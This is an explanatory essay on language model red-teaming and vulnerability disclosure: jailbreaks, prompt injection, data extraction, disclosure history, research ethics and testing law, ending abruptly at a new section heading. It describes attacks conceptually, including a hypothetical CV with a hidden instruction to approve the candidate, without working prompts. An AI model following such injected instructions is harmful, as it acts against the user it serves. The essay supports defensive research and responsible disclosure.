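# Researching and disclosing language model vulnerabilities: defensive purpose, harmful output and duties to developers

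## What counts as a language model vulnerability, and whom it affects

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous collections of writing and offer them as chatbots, coding tools and components of other firms' software. This training also enables a model to produce text that its developer doesn't want anyone to have, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. Researchers test models to find out how people can obtain such text, or how an outsider can make a model act against its user's interests. This testing is usually called red teaming when its aim is to improve the system.

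A description that lets a developer repair a weakness in a language model often lets someone else exploit it too. The proof that the weakness exists may itself be text the developer tried to stop the model from producing.

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what such testing finds, covering any reportable defect in an AI system, including unsafe behaviour that nobody tried to provoke. A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction and does not cover models that merely get facts wrong.

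### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs, typically classifiers, that check the request or the answer and block whatever looks dangerous. Developers now combine these safeguards, so a harmful request has to get past several of them.

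A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The model's user does this to get something the developer has forbidden. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, gives an example from the early days of ChatGPT, when adding one piece of text got the model to answer questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons and prohibited sexual content.

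Prompt injection often has a different victim. The attacker gets their own text in front of a model working for somebody else, and the model follows it as a legitimate instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker never uses the system themselves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter who uses a model to screen job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If the model can also send messages or call other software, the attacker in effect gains those abilities.

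Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce passages from its training data. If those passages contain names, addresses or correspondence, the attacker obtains them.

### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

An ordinary software bug is a mistake in a specific part of the code, and correcting the code removes it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why this makes weaknesses easier to publish in software than in other fields. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fixes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Researchers can rely on these conditions much less with language models.

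A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. OpenAI reported in 2019 that even on familiar topics, only about half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable. Jailbreak results vary in the same way, so a researcher has to report how often a jailbreak works, and a developer who tries it once and sees a refusal has learned very little.

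A fix may block one technique without removing its cause. David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that no input could become a command. Language models have no such separation, because everything in the prompt is text from which they predict more text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that filtering known phrases does little because attackers can reword them endlessly. He advises restricting what the surrounding system can do and not using language models for jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

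His argument concerns prompt injection. CNAS makes a related one about jailbreaks: a model learns where to refuse from examples, so the boundary it learns is approximate and somebody can find the gaps. The argument doesn't establish how much work that takes. By January 2026, Anthropic had reported 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrow ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results suggest that one system's strong result is poor evidence about the next, but they don't show that a good defence weakened in three months, because they concern different companies' systems. Tighter safeguards also turn away more people with harmless questions.

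One flaw may also affect several developers. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on, and they observe that different kinds of model can often be attacked with the same techniques for getting around restrictions. Other companies may also build many products on each model, and those products can inherit its weaknesses. Someone who finds a bug in a word processor usually knows whom to write to, but a person who jailbreaks a chatbot may have found a problem at four or five companies and cannot be sure which ones without trying the attack on each.

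Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers it acquires in training, also called weights). The developer may release a safer version later but cannot recall or patch the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing. A flaw in such a model is more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. He saw no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the locks, which building owners around the world would have had to do by hand.

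### Dual use, misuse and harmful output

Knowledge and tools are dual use if they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Misuse is the act of using them for harm. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a 2025 survey of research on the security of language technology, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues note that "dual use" used to refer to civilian versus military use, and that some recent writing treats it as a synonym for misuse. They distinguish the two terms. One of their examples is remote-desktop software, which technicians use to repair computers from a distance and intruders use to keep access to a network they have broken into. The software is dual use even before an intruder connects and misuses it.

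A researcher who writes up a jailbreak with good intentions is not misusing anything, but the write-up may still be dual use, because that depends on what a reader could do with it. Of the 80 peer-reviewed papers that Lent and colleagues examined, 37% mentioned misuse and none discussed dual use. About half did not discuss ethics at all, and some authors, mostly those proposing defences, declared their work free of risk.

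A study that gets past a safeguard also leaves behind harmful output, meaning model-generated text, code or images that are dangerous, illegal, abusive or private. Different kinds of harmful output hurt people in different ways.

- Dangerous instructions, for instance for making a chemical weapon, do harm only if they are right, and a computer scientist may be in no position to tell. What counts is uplift, meaning whatever a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow.
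- Working malicious code needs less from its reader. Someone who could never have written it may still be able to run it.
- Illegal material is whatever the law forbids people to make or hold, sexual images of children being the plainest case. Here the harm and the offence can begin with the making, before anyone else has seen the file.
- Abusive text, such as hate speech or threats, injures the people at whom it is aimed, and it is unpleasant for the researchers who have to read and score it.
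- Private data concerns a real person, who had no say in the experiment.

These categories are rough. A phishing message, written to trick someone out of a password, is a deception that works more like a tool than an insult. It also contains private data if it uses the target's real details.

### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Software security experts have argued for decades about what to do with dangerous findings, and AI researchers took much of their vocabulary from that argument. Traditionally, people who knew of a weakness kept it secret, which helped little once intruders had found it themselves. In November 1988 a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disabled large parts of the early internet. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, says in its history that the response was uncoordinated, with much duplicated effort and conflicting fixes. The US defence research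 agency DARPA responded by setting up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, on 14 November according to Communications of the ACM. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, still mediates between the people who find flaws and the people who can fix them.

Many researchers lost patience with secrecy in the following decade and turned to full disclosure, which means giving everyone the information about a weakness. An advocate writing for USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, said the only purpose of full disclosure was to give security-minded people what they need to judge a risk and act on it, not to embarrass software makers. In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Elias Levy of the website SecurityFocus said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years, but that publishing working attack code was still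 the most contentious part. CERT/CC itself became somewhat more open in 2000, when it issued a policy on releasing information about flaws to the public, according to Gray Hat Hacking's *CERT’s Current Process*.

Coordinated disclosure emerged as a practice between the two. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, they work on a remedy during an agreed period of silence, called an embargo, and then one or both sides publish. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes how information passes from finders to the affected parties and eventually to the public, along with any available mitigations. The argument for an embargo is that attackers can act quickly once a flaw is public. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security firm Rapid7 that, for more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities, attacks began within a day of disclosure. The argument for ending the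 embargo is that defenders outside the company cannot protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about.

### GPT-2 and staged release

This vocabulary reached language models in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that the company feared, among them misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security.

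By May, OpenAI had adopted staged release for the experiment, publishing progressively larger versions of the model and leaving time after each to study its effects. It released a version with roughly 350 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected partners received the larger versions early to research questions such as how readily people believed the model's text.

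By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he then talked with OpenAI and others and kept his copy private. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It is hard to judge from nine months without visible misuse whether the delay prevented any, because nobody could observe what would have happened with an immediate release.

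The borrowed terms also fitted GPT-2 imperfectly. A software embargo normally ends when the patch is ready, but GPT-2 had no defect to patch. OpenAI was withholding a capability, and the nearest thing to a remedy was a public that was harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe found that OpenAI's critics relied on the same analogy. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe answered this kind of reasoning with the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising others by their voices, which no company can fix with an update. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is closer to the software case, because a single company runs the model and can change it for everyone at once, even if the change blocks only one method of attack.

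Researchers adopted the terms of computer security faster than the practice of coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues found no explicit statement of it in any of the 80 papers they reviewed. This is partly because many of the researchers had attacked old models or models they had trained themselves, but the papers on OpenAI's proprietary models contained no such statement either.

### The parties

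CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a software flaw, the reporter, the vendor, the deployer who has to install the fix, and the coordinator. Most of these roles carry over to language models. Researchers find and report flaws, usually without a mandate from the company whose model they test. Developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic are the vendors. Companies that build products on the models are roughly deployers. They can limit what their own products do, but they depend heavily on the developer because they cannot retrain another company's hosted model.

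A user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the target in a prompt injection, and users with innocent questions are worse served when a developer tightens its safeguards. Vulnerabilities can also harm people who have never used a language model, such as a person whose address was in the training data or a group targeted with machine-written abuse. Researchers are seldom accountable to either. Some language communities get less of the research. In Lent and colleagues' sample, 97% of the papers dealt with English, although early studies suggest that multilingual models may be easier to attack than English-only ones.

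Governments test models before release, as the UK institute does, and have begun to intervene afterward. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by issuing an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute.

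## Showing that a study is defensive before it starts

A researcher who plans to attack a language model owes other people a reason to believe that the work will protect more of them than it endangers. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers will find the flaw anyway.
2. If researchers find it first, there is time to repair it.
3. Someone will make that repair.
4. The study does less harm than it prevents.

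If all four premises are true, the study is defensive in its effects, whatever the researchers' motives. Each premise is a factual claim that could be false, and a researcher can check most of them before running an experiment. Legal permission to test is a separate condition.

### What would show a premise false

Attackers may never find a flaw if finding it takes access they don't have. Developers sometimes give outside testers early access to a model, or switch off one safeguard so that the testers can study another. Other people may be unable to find a weakness that appears only under those conditions. Attackers may also have no reason to look, because someone who can get the same instructions from a library book won't spend a week on a jailbreak. To test the premise that attackers would find the flaw anyway, a researcher can estimate how much effort the search would take an outsider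 and look for reports of attackers trying something similar. Attackers would also have to find the flaw soon. If they would need ten years, the developer will probably have retired the model by then.

The argument that attackers would find a flaw anyway works best when the developer has missed the flaw but a determined outsider would find it. The developer may well already know about a flaw that is very easy to find, and attackers may not find one that only a well-equipped laboratory could discover.

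A head start on attackers is worth nothing if they are already using the flaw, although a study may still help to measure the damage. It is also worth little if no repair exists. Lent and colleagues point out that some defects are endemic to a model or would require prohibitively expensive retraining. They give the example of LAION-5B, a public training dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The dataset's creators took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. Lent and colleagues still favour disclosure in such cases because it lets the people affected make informed decisions. To show that a study is defensive, a researcher should therefore be able to name a protective step that becomes possible once the flaw is known, such as withdrawing a feature or warning users, even if a complete repair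 is not possible.

Whether anyone will take that step depends partly on the developer, who may have gone out of business or stopped maintaining the model. It also depends on the researcher, since a developer can't fix a vulnerability that nobody has reported. As a good example from outside their survey, Lent and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who reported a vulnerability to OpenAI in 2024 and released their paper after the company had responded and mitigated the risk. Before starting, a team can find out whether the developer accepts the kind of report the team expects to write, and what happened to earlier reports.

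The study may still do more harm than it prevents. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) lists several ways security research can hurt people: it may expose sensitive information, disrupt services, or give malicious actors tools and methods they lacked. Much of this risk depends on the study's design. Lent and colleagues describe how Singla and colleagues scanned web traffic to study the war's effects on Ukraine's critical infrastructure. A careless scan could have knocked out systems that civilians relied on. The team kept its scans from interrupting traffic, let users opt out, protected the sensitive data it recovered, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publication.

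The benefit is much harder to estimate than the harm, because nobody can observe the attacks that a repair prevented. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it tried to judge whether withholding GPT-2 had worked. Researchers can seldom prove that a study's benefit outweighs its harm, but they can often reduce the expected harm enough that even a modest benefit would outweigh it. Lent and colleagues add that dropping a study can also do harm if it leaves people exposed to a flaw that nobody else is looking for. That is a fair point, but it assumes that attackers will find the flaw, so it can't be used as evidence that they will.

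### How authors have justified such work

Published papers seldom contain the whole argument. Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", collecting 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and then 20 from 2024. In each paper they looked for an ethics section, read the parts where authors usually reflect on consequences, and then searched the full text for words beginning with "ethic".

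The researchers who surveyed the papers found that 41 ignored ethics, none mentioned coordinated disclosure, and 36% offered no usable code. They count the missing code as a failing because it slows down defenders who want to test their own systems. Researchers studying backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, worried most about misuse. One team that proposed a defence warned that attackers could study it to get around it.

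Some authors may have told a developer without mentioning it in their paper. The count does show, however, that reviewers accepted these papers without a written account of who might be hurt or who had been warned.

It is less clear how far the result applies to today's jailbreak research. None of the search terms targeted jailbreaks or prompt injection. Lent and colleagues left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results, and they excluded preprints, where much work on attacks first appears. They estimate that their sample covers more than 35% of the relevant papers at the main language-technology venues, but it is under 3% of the 2,782 publications they found across all venues. Silence about disclosure is also less worrying for the self-trained models in the sample, because only the author is affected. The survey is good evidence about one academic community up to 2024 and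 weaker evidence about people who attack commercial chatbots now.

Researchers who build hacking tools have a more obvious reason to explain themselves, and most of them do. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 16 papers describing 15 systems that use a language model to break into computers. Here the model carries out the attack rather than being its target, but researchers justify the work in the same way. Authors mentioned ethics for 13 of the 15 systems, although only one paper mentioned an ethics board. All of them gave much the same motive, which is that organisations need penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and these tests are expensive.

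Two-thirds of the publications also defended the decision to do the research. The most common argument, made in 60%, was that such research helps defenders prepare. In 20%, the authors said their system was not yet sophisticated enough for real use. Two papers cited evidence that attackers already use language models, two described their research as continuing existing work, and two appealed to transparency.

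Only the two papers with evidence about attackers did much to support the premise that attackers would develop the same capabilities anyway. "Helping defenders prepare" is an aim, but readers still have to guess which defenders will do what. Calling a system too weak to be dangerous makes the study look safer, but it also makes the warning less urgent. Happe and Cito found that one team reported full success in five of ten realistic test environments and partial success in nine, but wrote in its ethics section that the tool's limited capabilities would limit the harm it could do. Happe and Cito recommend that a study's account of its impact agree with its results, which would rule out such a mismatch.

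Happe and Cito noticed a similar gap in the precautions. About half of the papers described an isolated test environment, but these typically protect the researchers' own equipment, not necessarily anyone else. Another team tried its system on about 50 websites and found one vulnerability, but couldn't reach the site's creator, who could have fixed it. Happe and Cito also ask how that team had obtained approval to test the sites at all. They themselves wrote or co-wrote three of the papers under review, and they lean towards releasing this kind of tool.

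### Attacks that teach defenders nothing new

A study can be harmless to run and still fail as defence if the developer learns nothing from it. Javier Rando argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that most jailbreak research had reached this point. He considered the early jailbreaks real discoveries because they showed that a user could defeat a model's refusals by rewording a request. Later researchers automated the search for jailbreaks and carried attacks from one model to another. After that, he says, the field became a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains. A typical paper now alters a well-known method and reports a success rate 5% higher.

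Rando compares this with the buffer overflow, a classic error where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. After the first famous paper on it, the contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways of exploiting the error or defences against it, and security researchers did not write hundreds more papers about the same attack. He also observed that researchers who measured how well a model resists jailbreaks were still using an early automated attack and ignoring its slightly improved successors, even though evaluators ought to be the people most interested in a better attack.

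If he is right, a variant of a known jailbreak is hard to justify as defensive. The developer can block the variant, but the underlying weakness remains, and in the meantime the paper has given attackers a working method. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), a position paper, argues that goals such as making a model produce "harmful" answers are hard to define formally, which makes progress hard to track. A gain as small as 5% may therefore reflect how someone scored the answers rather than a stronger attack.

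Rando reports several objections from his colleagues. One is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people would achieve more on more promising problems. He also accepts another objection, that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance and reviewers should therefore share the task.

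A better reply is that fixing a particular jailbreak can protect people who are using the model today. A company that runs a hosted chatbot can block the jailbreak and so stop whoever was about to use it, even if nobody has learned anything about language models in general. Rando partly agrees. He grants that deployed systems have become more robust in practice, mostly because they are now closed systems with many components. He considers this important for protecting users but denies that it solves the underlying problem.

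But this reply only justifies sending the variant to the developer, not publishing a conference paper, and Rando was complaining about papers. His test for a paper is whether it breaks a defence that people claim is robust, or examines a kind of system nobody has studied. A universal jailbreak against current combined safeguards, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, is a much stronger candidate than another fictional scenario that jailbreaks an old model.

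### Consequences and duties

So far the argument has been about whether a study prevents more harm than it causes. Some objections do not depend on that comparison, for instance that the researchers had no right to use a stranger's data, however useful the result.

Security researchers usually approach such questions through the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 *Menlo Report*. The *Menlo Report* takes three principles from the *Belmont Report*, a 1970s document on the treatment of human research subjects, and adds a fourth for computer research.

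- Respect for Persons covers people's right to decide what happens to them, mainly through informed consent.
- Beneficence means identifying the likely benefits and harms, balancing them, and mitigating any harm that does occur.
- Justice concerns fairness in who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it.
- Respect for Law and Public Interest covers legal compliance, transparency and accountability.

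The Menlo principles apply to everyone the research may affect, including people who never agreed to take part. In language model research, the person at risk may be someone whose address was in the training data. The Menlo Report is now archived, but conferences still refer authors to it.

People who accept all four principles can still disagree. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, trace many such disagreements to two ways of reasoning. A consequentialist picks the choice whose outcome has the greatest net benefit. Someone who reasons from duties looks at what people are owed, such as privacy or the freedom to decide for themselves, and may reject a choice that violates those rights even if it has the better outcome.

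In their main example, Kohno and colleagues ask whether researchers who find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant should tell the government and the public. The manufacturer has gone out of business, and nobody can patch the device. They also stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, even after hearing about it. If patients are told, some may have the implant removed out of needless worry and lose its benefits.

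A consequentialist would keep quiet, because disclosure prevents no attacks and may cause some patients to lose their health. Someone who reasons from duties would disclose, because the implants are in the patients' bodies and the decision belongs to them. Among the Menlo principles, Beneficence likewise favours silence and Respect for Persons favours disclosure. The other two principles help less. Under Justice, the researchers would have to consider which patients could afford a replacement. Respect for Law and Public Interest probably favours telling at least the regulator, since secrecy would leave the researchers accountable to nobody.

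The stipulations say that no attackers are coming and nobody can make a repair, so the defensive argument gives no reason to disclose. Anyone who still thinks the patients should know is relying on their right to know rather than on preventing harm.

The conflict can also run the other way, when a study meets all four premises but extracts the private details of people who never agreed to it. This could happen if a team wants to show that a chatbot reveals personal records from its training data and expects the developer to fix the problem quickly. Sometimes a better design removes the conflict. Lent and colleagues praise a study in which Parikh and colleagues planted invented records in the training data and tried to recover those, so that the attack exposed no real person's details.

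Kohno and colleagues don't say which ethical framework is correct, and they warn researchers against deciding what to do and then picking a framework that justifies it. A team that has already run its experiments will find that mistake hard to avoid. Kohno and colleagues want researchers to consider ethics when deciding whether to do the research at all, and they accept that the answer will sometimes be no.

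### What ethics boards and conferences check

A university committee may not settle these questions. At American universities, an institutional review board approves research on people, but Kohno and colleagues explain that these boards can often examine only the direct treatment of research subjects. They also review medical research, and computer security is not their main concern. European institutions may discuss military uses of a result, but many have no formal ethical review of research ideas.

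A board that reviews research on human subjects may look closely at an experiment in which volunteers try to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot, but see nothing to review when the researchers do the same thing alone, even though the risk to outsiders could be identical. Boards also make mistakes about research they are meant to review. Kohno and colleagues describe a study in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to see whether the projects were vulnerable to such attacks. Neither the researchers nor their board had recognised this as research on human subjects. Open-source developers and security researchers both judged the study unethical, and its authors withdrew the paper.

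Conferences have stepped into part of this gap. The rules at USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, have changed every year recently:

| Edition | Rule on ethics |
|---|---|
| 2025 | USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly, but not to follow its guidelines exactly |
| 2026 | USENIX required an appendix of up to one page and could reject papers without review if it was missing or inadequate |
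| 2027 | USENIX strongly encourages an appendix but no longer requires one |

The current rules are in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised in July. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every submission and of its implications, and the organisers can reject a paper on those grounds or ask its authors for more information. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for studies with new or substantial risks. Authors must still say where reviewers can find their code and data or explain why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts papers on machine learning security, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, but their authors must also describe the attacker they have in mind, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is.

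USENIX refers authors to its 2026 guidelines for a model of what to write. Under these guidelines, authors should identify everyone the study may affect, including the research team, and then describe the possible harms, the steps taken against them and the harms that remain. They should explain the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it. They cannot rely solely on approval from a review board or on the fact that an earlier paper used the same method. It is also unethical under the guidelines to foresee a harmful effect, go ahead regardless and then advise future researchers on how to avoid it.

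NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes a lighter approach. Under its code of ethics, authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The conference rejects papers that omit its checklist on ethics and social impact. Some submissions also go to ethics reviewers, who advise the programme committee and suggest mitigations. According to NeurIPS (2026), this review is not meant to punish authors, and the committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, it gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

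USENIX and NeurIPS could give a researcher conflicting advice. In its guidelines, USENIX expects authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can show that a delay serves users better. NeurIPS advises researchers to follow the system owner's procedures, but the owner may set its own timetable or have no procedures.

Both conferences also review papers after the experiments are over. USENIX tells authors to consider ethics as early as possible, but its reviewers can't stop a study that has already exposed someone's data. For most language model research, then, nobody outside the team checks the justification in advance. The team has to write the justification down before starting and ideally show it to someone with no stake in whether the study goes ahead.

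### A justification, weak and then repaired

Suppose a university team wants to know whether AI assistants that sort incoming email will obey instructions hidden in a message from a stranger. It plans to test products from three companies. The study and the facts in it are invented. A first draft of the justification might read:

> Millions of people now use AI assistants to manage their email, so the security of these assistants is important. Attackers will discover hidden-instruction attacks sooner or later. Our study will raise awareness of the problem and help defenders prepare. We will run all experiments in a sandbox, our ethics board has raised no objection, and we will follow responsible disclosure practices.

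Nothing here is obviously untrue, but the paragraph would fit almost any study of the subject. "Sooner or later" is too vague to be wrong. Defenders have known about prompt injection for years, so raising awareness of it does little to help them. Nobody in the paragraph is responsible for fixing anything. The sandbox protects the team's computers, but the people at risk are the owners of other mailboxes. The ethics board may only have checked whether the study had human participants.

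There is a harder problem too. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the team has to say what else a head start would allow the companies to do. A repaired version could read:

> All three companies claim that their assistants ignore instructions in messages from strangers, but no independent team has tested this. Security firms have reported criminals sending such messages to users of similar products. The attack needs only an ordinary email account, so we expect criminals to try it on these assistants within months. We do not expect anyone to fix the underlying weakness, but each company can make its assistant ask the owner before it sends or deletes anything. All three accept reports of this kind, and we will report each successful attack on the day we confirm it. We will test only accounts that we own, fill them with invented messages and send too few test messages to slow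 the service for others. If a test message reaches anyone else, we will stop and tell the company. Our paper could still help someone copy the attack, so we will decide what to publish after the companies have replied. If we find only variants of attacks they already know, we will send them the results and not write a paper. A colleague outside the project has read this plan and can tell us not to begin.

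## Legal permission to test, and material that may not be made

The university team in the invented example plans to test only its own email accounts, which keeps other people's mail out of the study. But the accounts are on computers belonging to three companies, and each company sets conditions for using them. A team can break a contract or commit a crime by running a study, even if it has a good justification for the study.

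Testers face legal risks under contracts, computer-misuse laws and content laws. A developer's terms of service are a contract, and if a tester breaks them, the developer can close the account or sue. Computer-misuse laws make it a crime to get into a computer without permission. Content laws forbid people to make or hold certain material, regardless of who owns the computer or what the owner has permitted.

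How much each of these matters depends on where the model runs.

| Source of risk | Hosted model | Downloaded weights on the researcher's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's terms | The developer can monitor use, close the account or sue | A licence may restrict some uses, but the developer can't see them or switch the model off |
| Computer-misuse law | Relevant, because the model runs on somebody else's computer | Rarely relevant, because the researcher owns the computer |
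| Content law | Applies in full | Applies in full, and the researcher makes and stores the material |

Downloading the weights therefore removes most of the first two risks, unless the researcher runs the model on a rented server, whose owner will have its own terms. But a hosted chatbot usually has classifiers that the download lacks, so a team must test the chatbot itself to find out whether a jailbreak gets past them. The risk of breaking content law is, if anything, greater on one's own machine, because no company's filter will stop an illegal image before it is saved.

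### What developers' terms forbid

Most developers publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with a model. Longpre and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaking this policy also breaches the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or go to court. A jailbreak study almost inevitably breaks the policy, because the researcher has to ask for something forbidden to find out whether the model will provide it.

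Other clauses can restrict how a researcher tests a model as well as what they ask it for. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". A company that reads these bans broadly could apply them to a script that sends a model ten thousand prompts.

Researchers' more immediate worry is losing their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban can end a study halfway through and prevent the researcher from checking whether the developer's repair works. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the same 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, found that companies' rules on outside testing were "inconsistent,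 opaque, and burdensome". Researchers who applied to access programmes got no reply, so they had to wait or go ahead and risk their accounts. The comparison covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it records how companies behaved then and may not reflect their present terms.

### Computer-misuse law after Van Buren

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors and companies used to argue that people exceeded authorised access whenever they broke the owner's rules of use. On that reading, an ordinary jailbreak could be a federal crime.

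The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The offence covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and Van Buren was entitled to access the record, even though he did so for an improper purpose.

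A customer who types a jailbreak into the ordinary chat window can argue that the gate was up. This argument has two weaknesses. The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. It is also unclear what would count as a gate in a language model. A developer might say that any answer behind a safeguard is off limits. The customer could reply that no such answer existed until the model composed it, so there was nothing to be kept out of. That reply is weaker for training-data extraction, because the extracted text existed before anyone asked for it.

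Some conduct is risky on any reading of *Van Buren*. A researcher who borrows someone's login, or uses a prompt injection to reach another customer's files, has gained access without the owner's permission. Opening a new account after a ban may also count as unauthorized access, since the company has withdrawn its permission. The Act separately covers intentional damage to a computer, and it lets private parties sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

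In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Researchers qualify if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care not to harm anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Somebody who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, later industry promises tried to extend this policy to AI.

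The policy helps researchers, but it only instructs federal prosecutors about one statute. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws, companies can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also covers only security research. Finding a way to steal a user's messages plainly qualifies, but measuring how often a chatbot encourages self-harm may not. Klyman and colleagues likewise complained that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

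Researchers elsewhere have less legal protection. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and as passed it included no defence for research. In evidence to Parliament in 2026, NCC Group, a British security company, still listed modernising cybercrime law as an open question. In the European Union, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A later directive, NIS2, requires each state to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure but lets the states decide whether to protect researchers from liability. Belgium protects those who meet its conditions. A team with members in several countries has to check the law in each.

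### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

American copyright law creates a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. A chatbot contains copyrighted software, so researchers worried that a company could claim its safeguards were such a measure.

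The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one already covered good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another for research on AI trustworthiness, such as testing a model for bias or harmful output. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported the request.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024 but acknowledged that such red teaming was valuable. The reasoning was that section 1201 was not the main obstacle, since researchers feared account bans and restrictive terms, and an exemption from copyright law would remove neither. The Copyright Office also concluded that many of the techniques they described did not circumvent an access control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treated the refusal as a partial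 success for this reason. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that such techniques do not violate section 1201.

Researchers who only send prompts are probably better off than the refusal suggests. They still lack the certainty of an exemption, because a court could disagree with the Office, and the clarification doesn't help anyone who breaks the encryption on a model file. The exemptions from the 2024 round last until October 2027, so researchers can ask again in the next round.

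### Promises not to sue or ban

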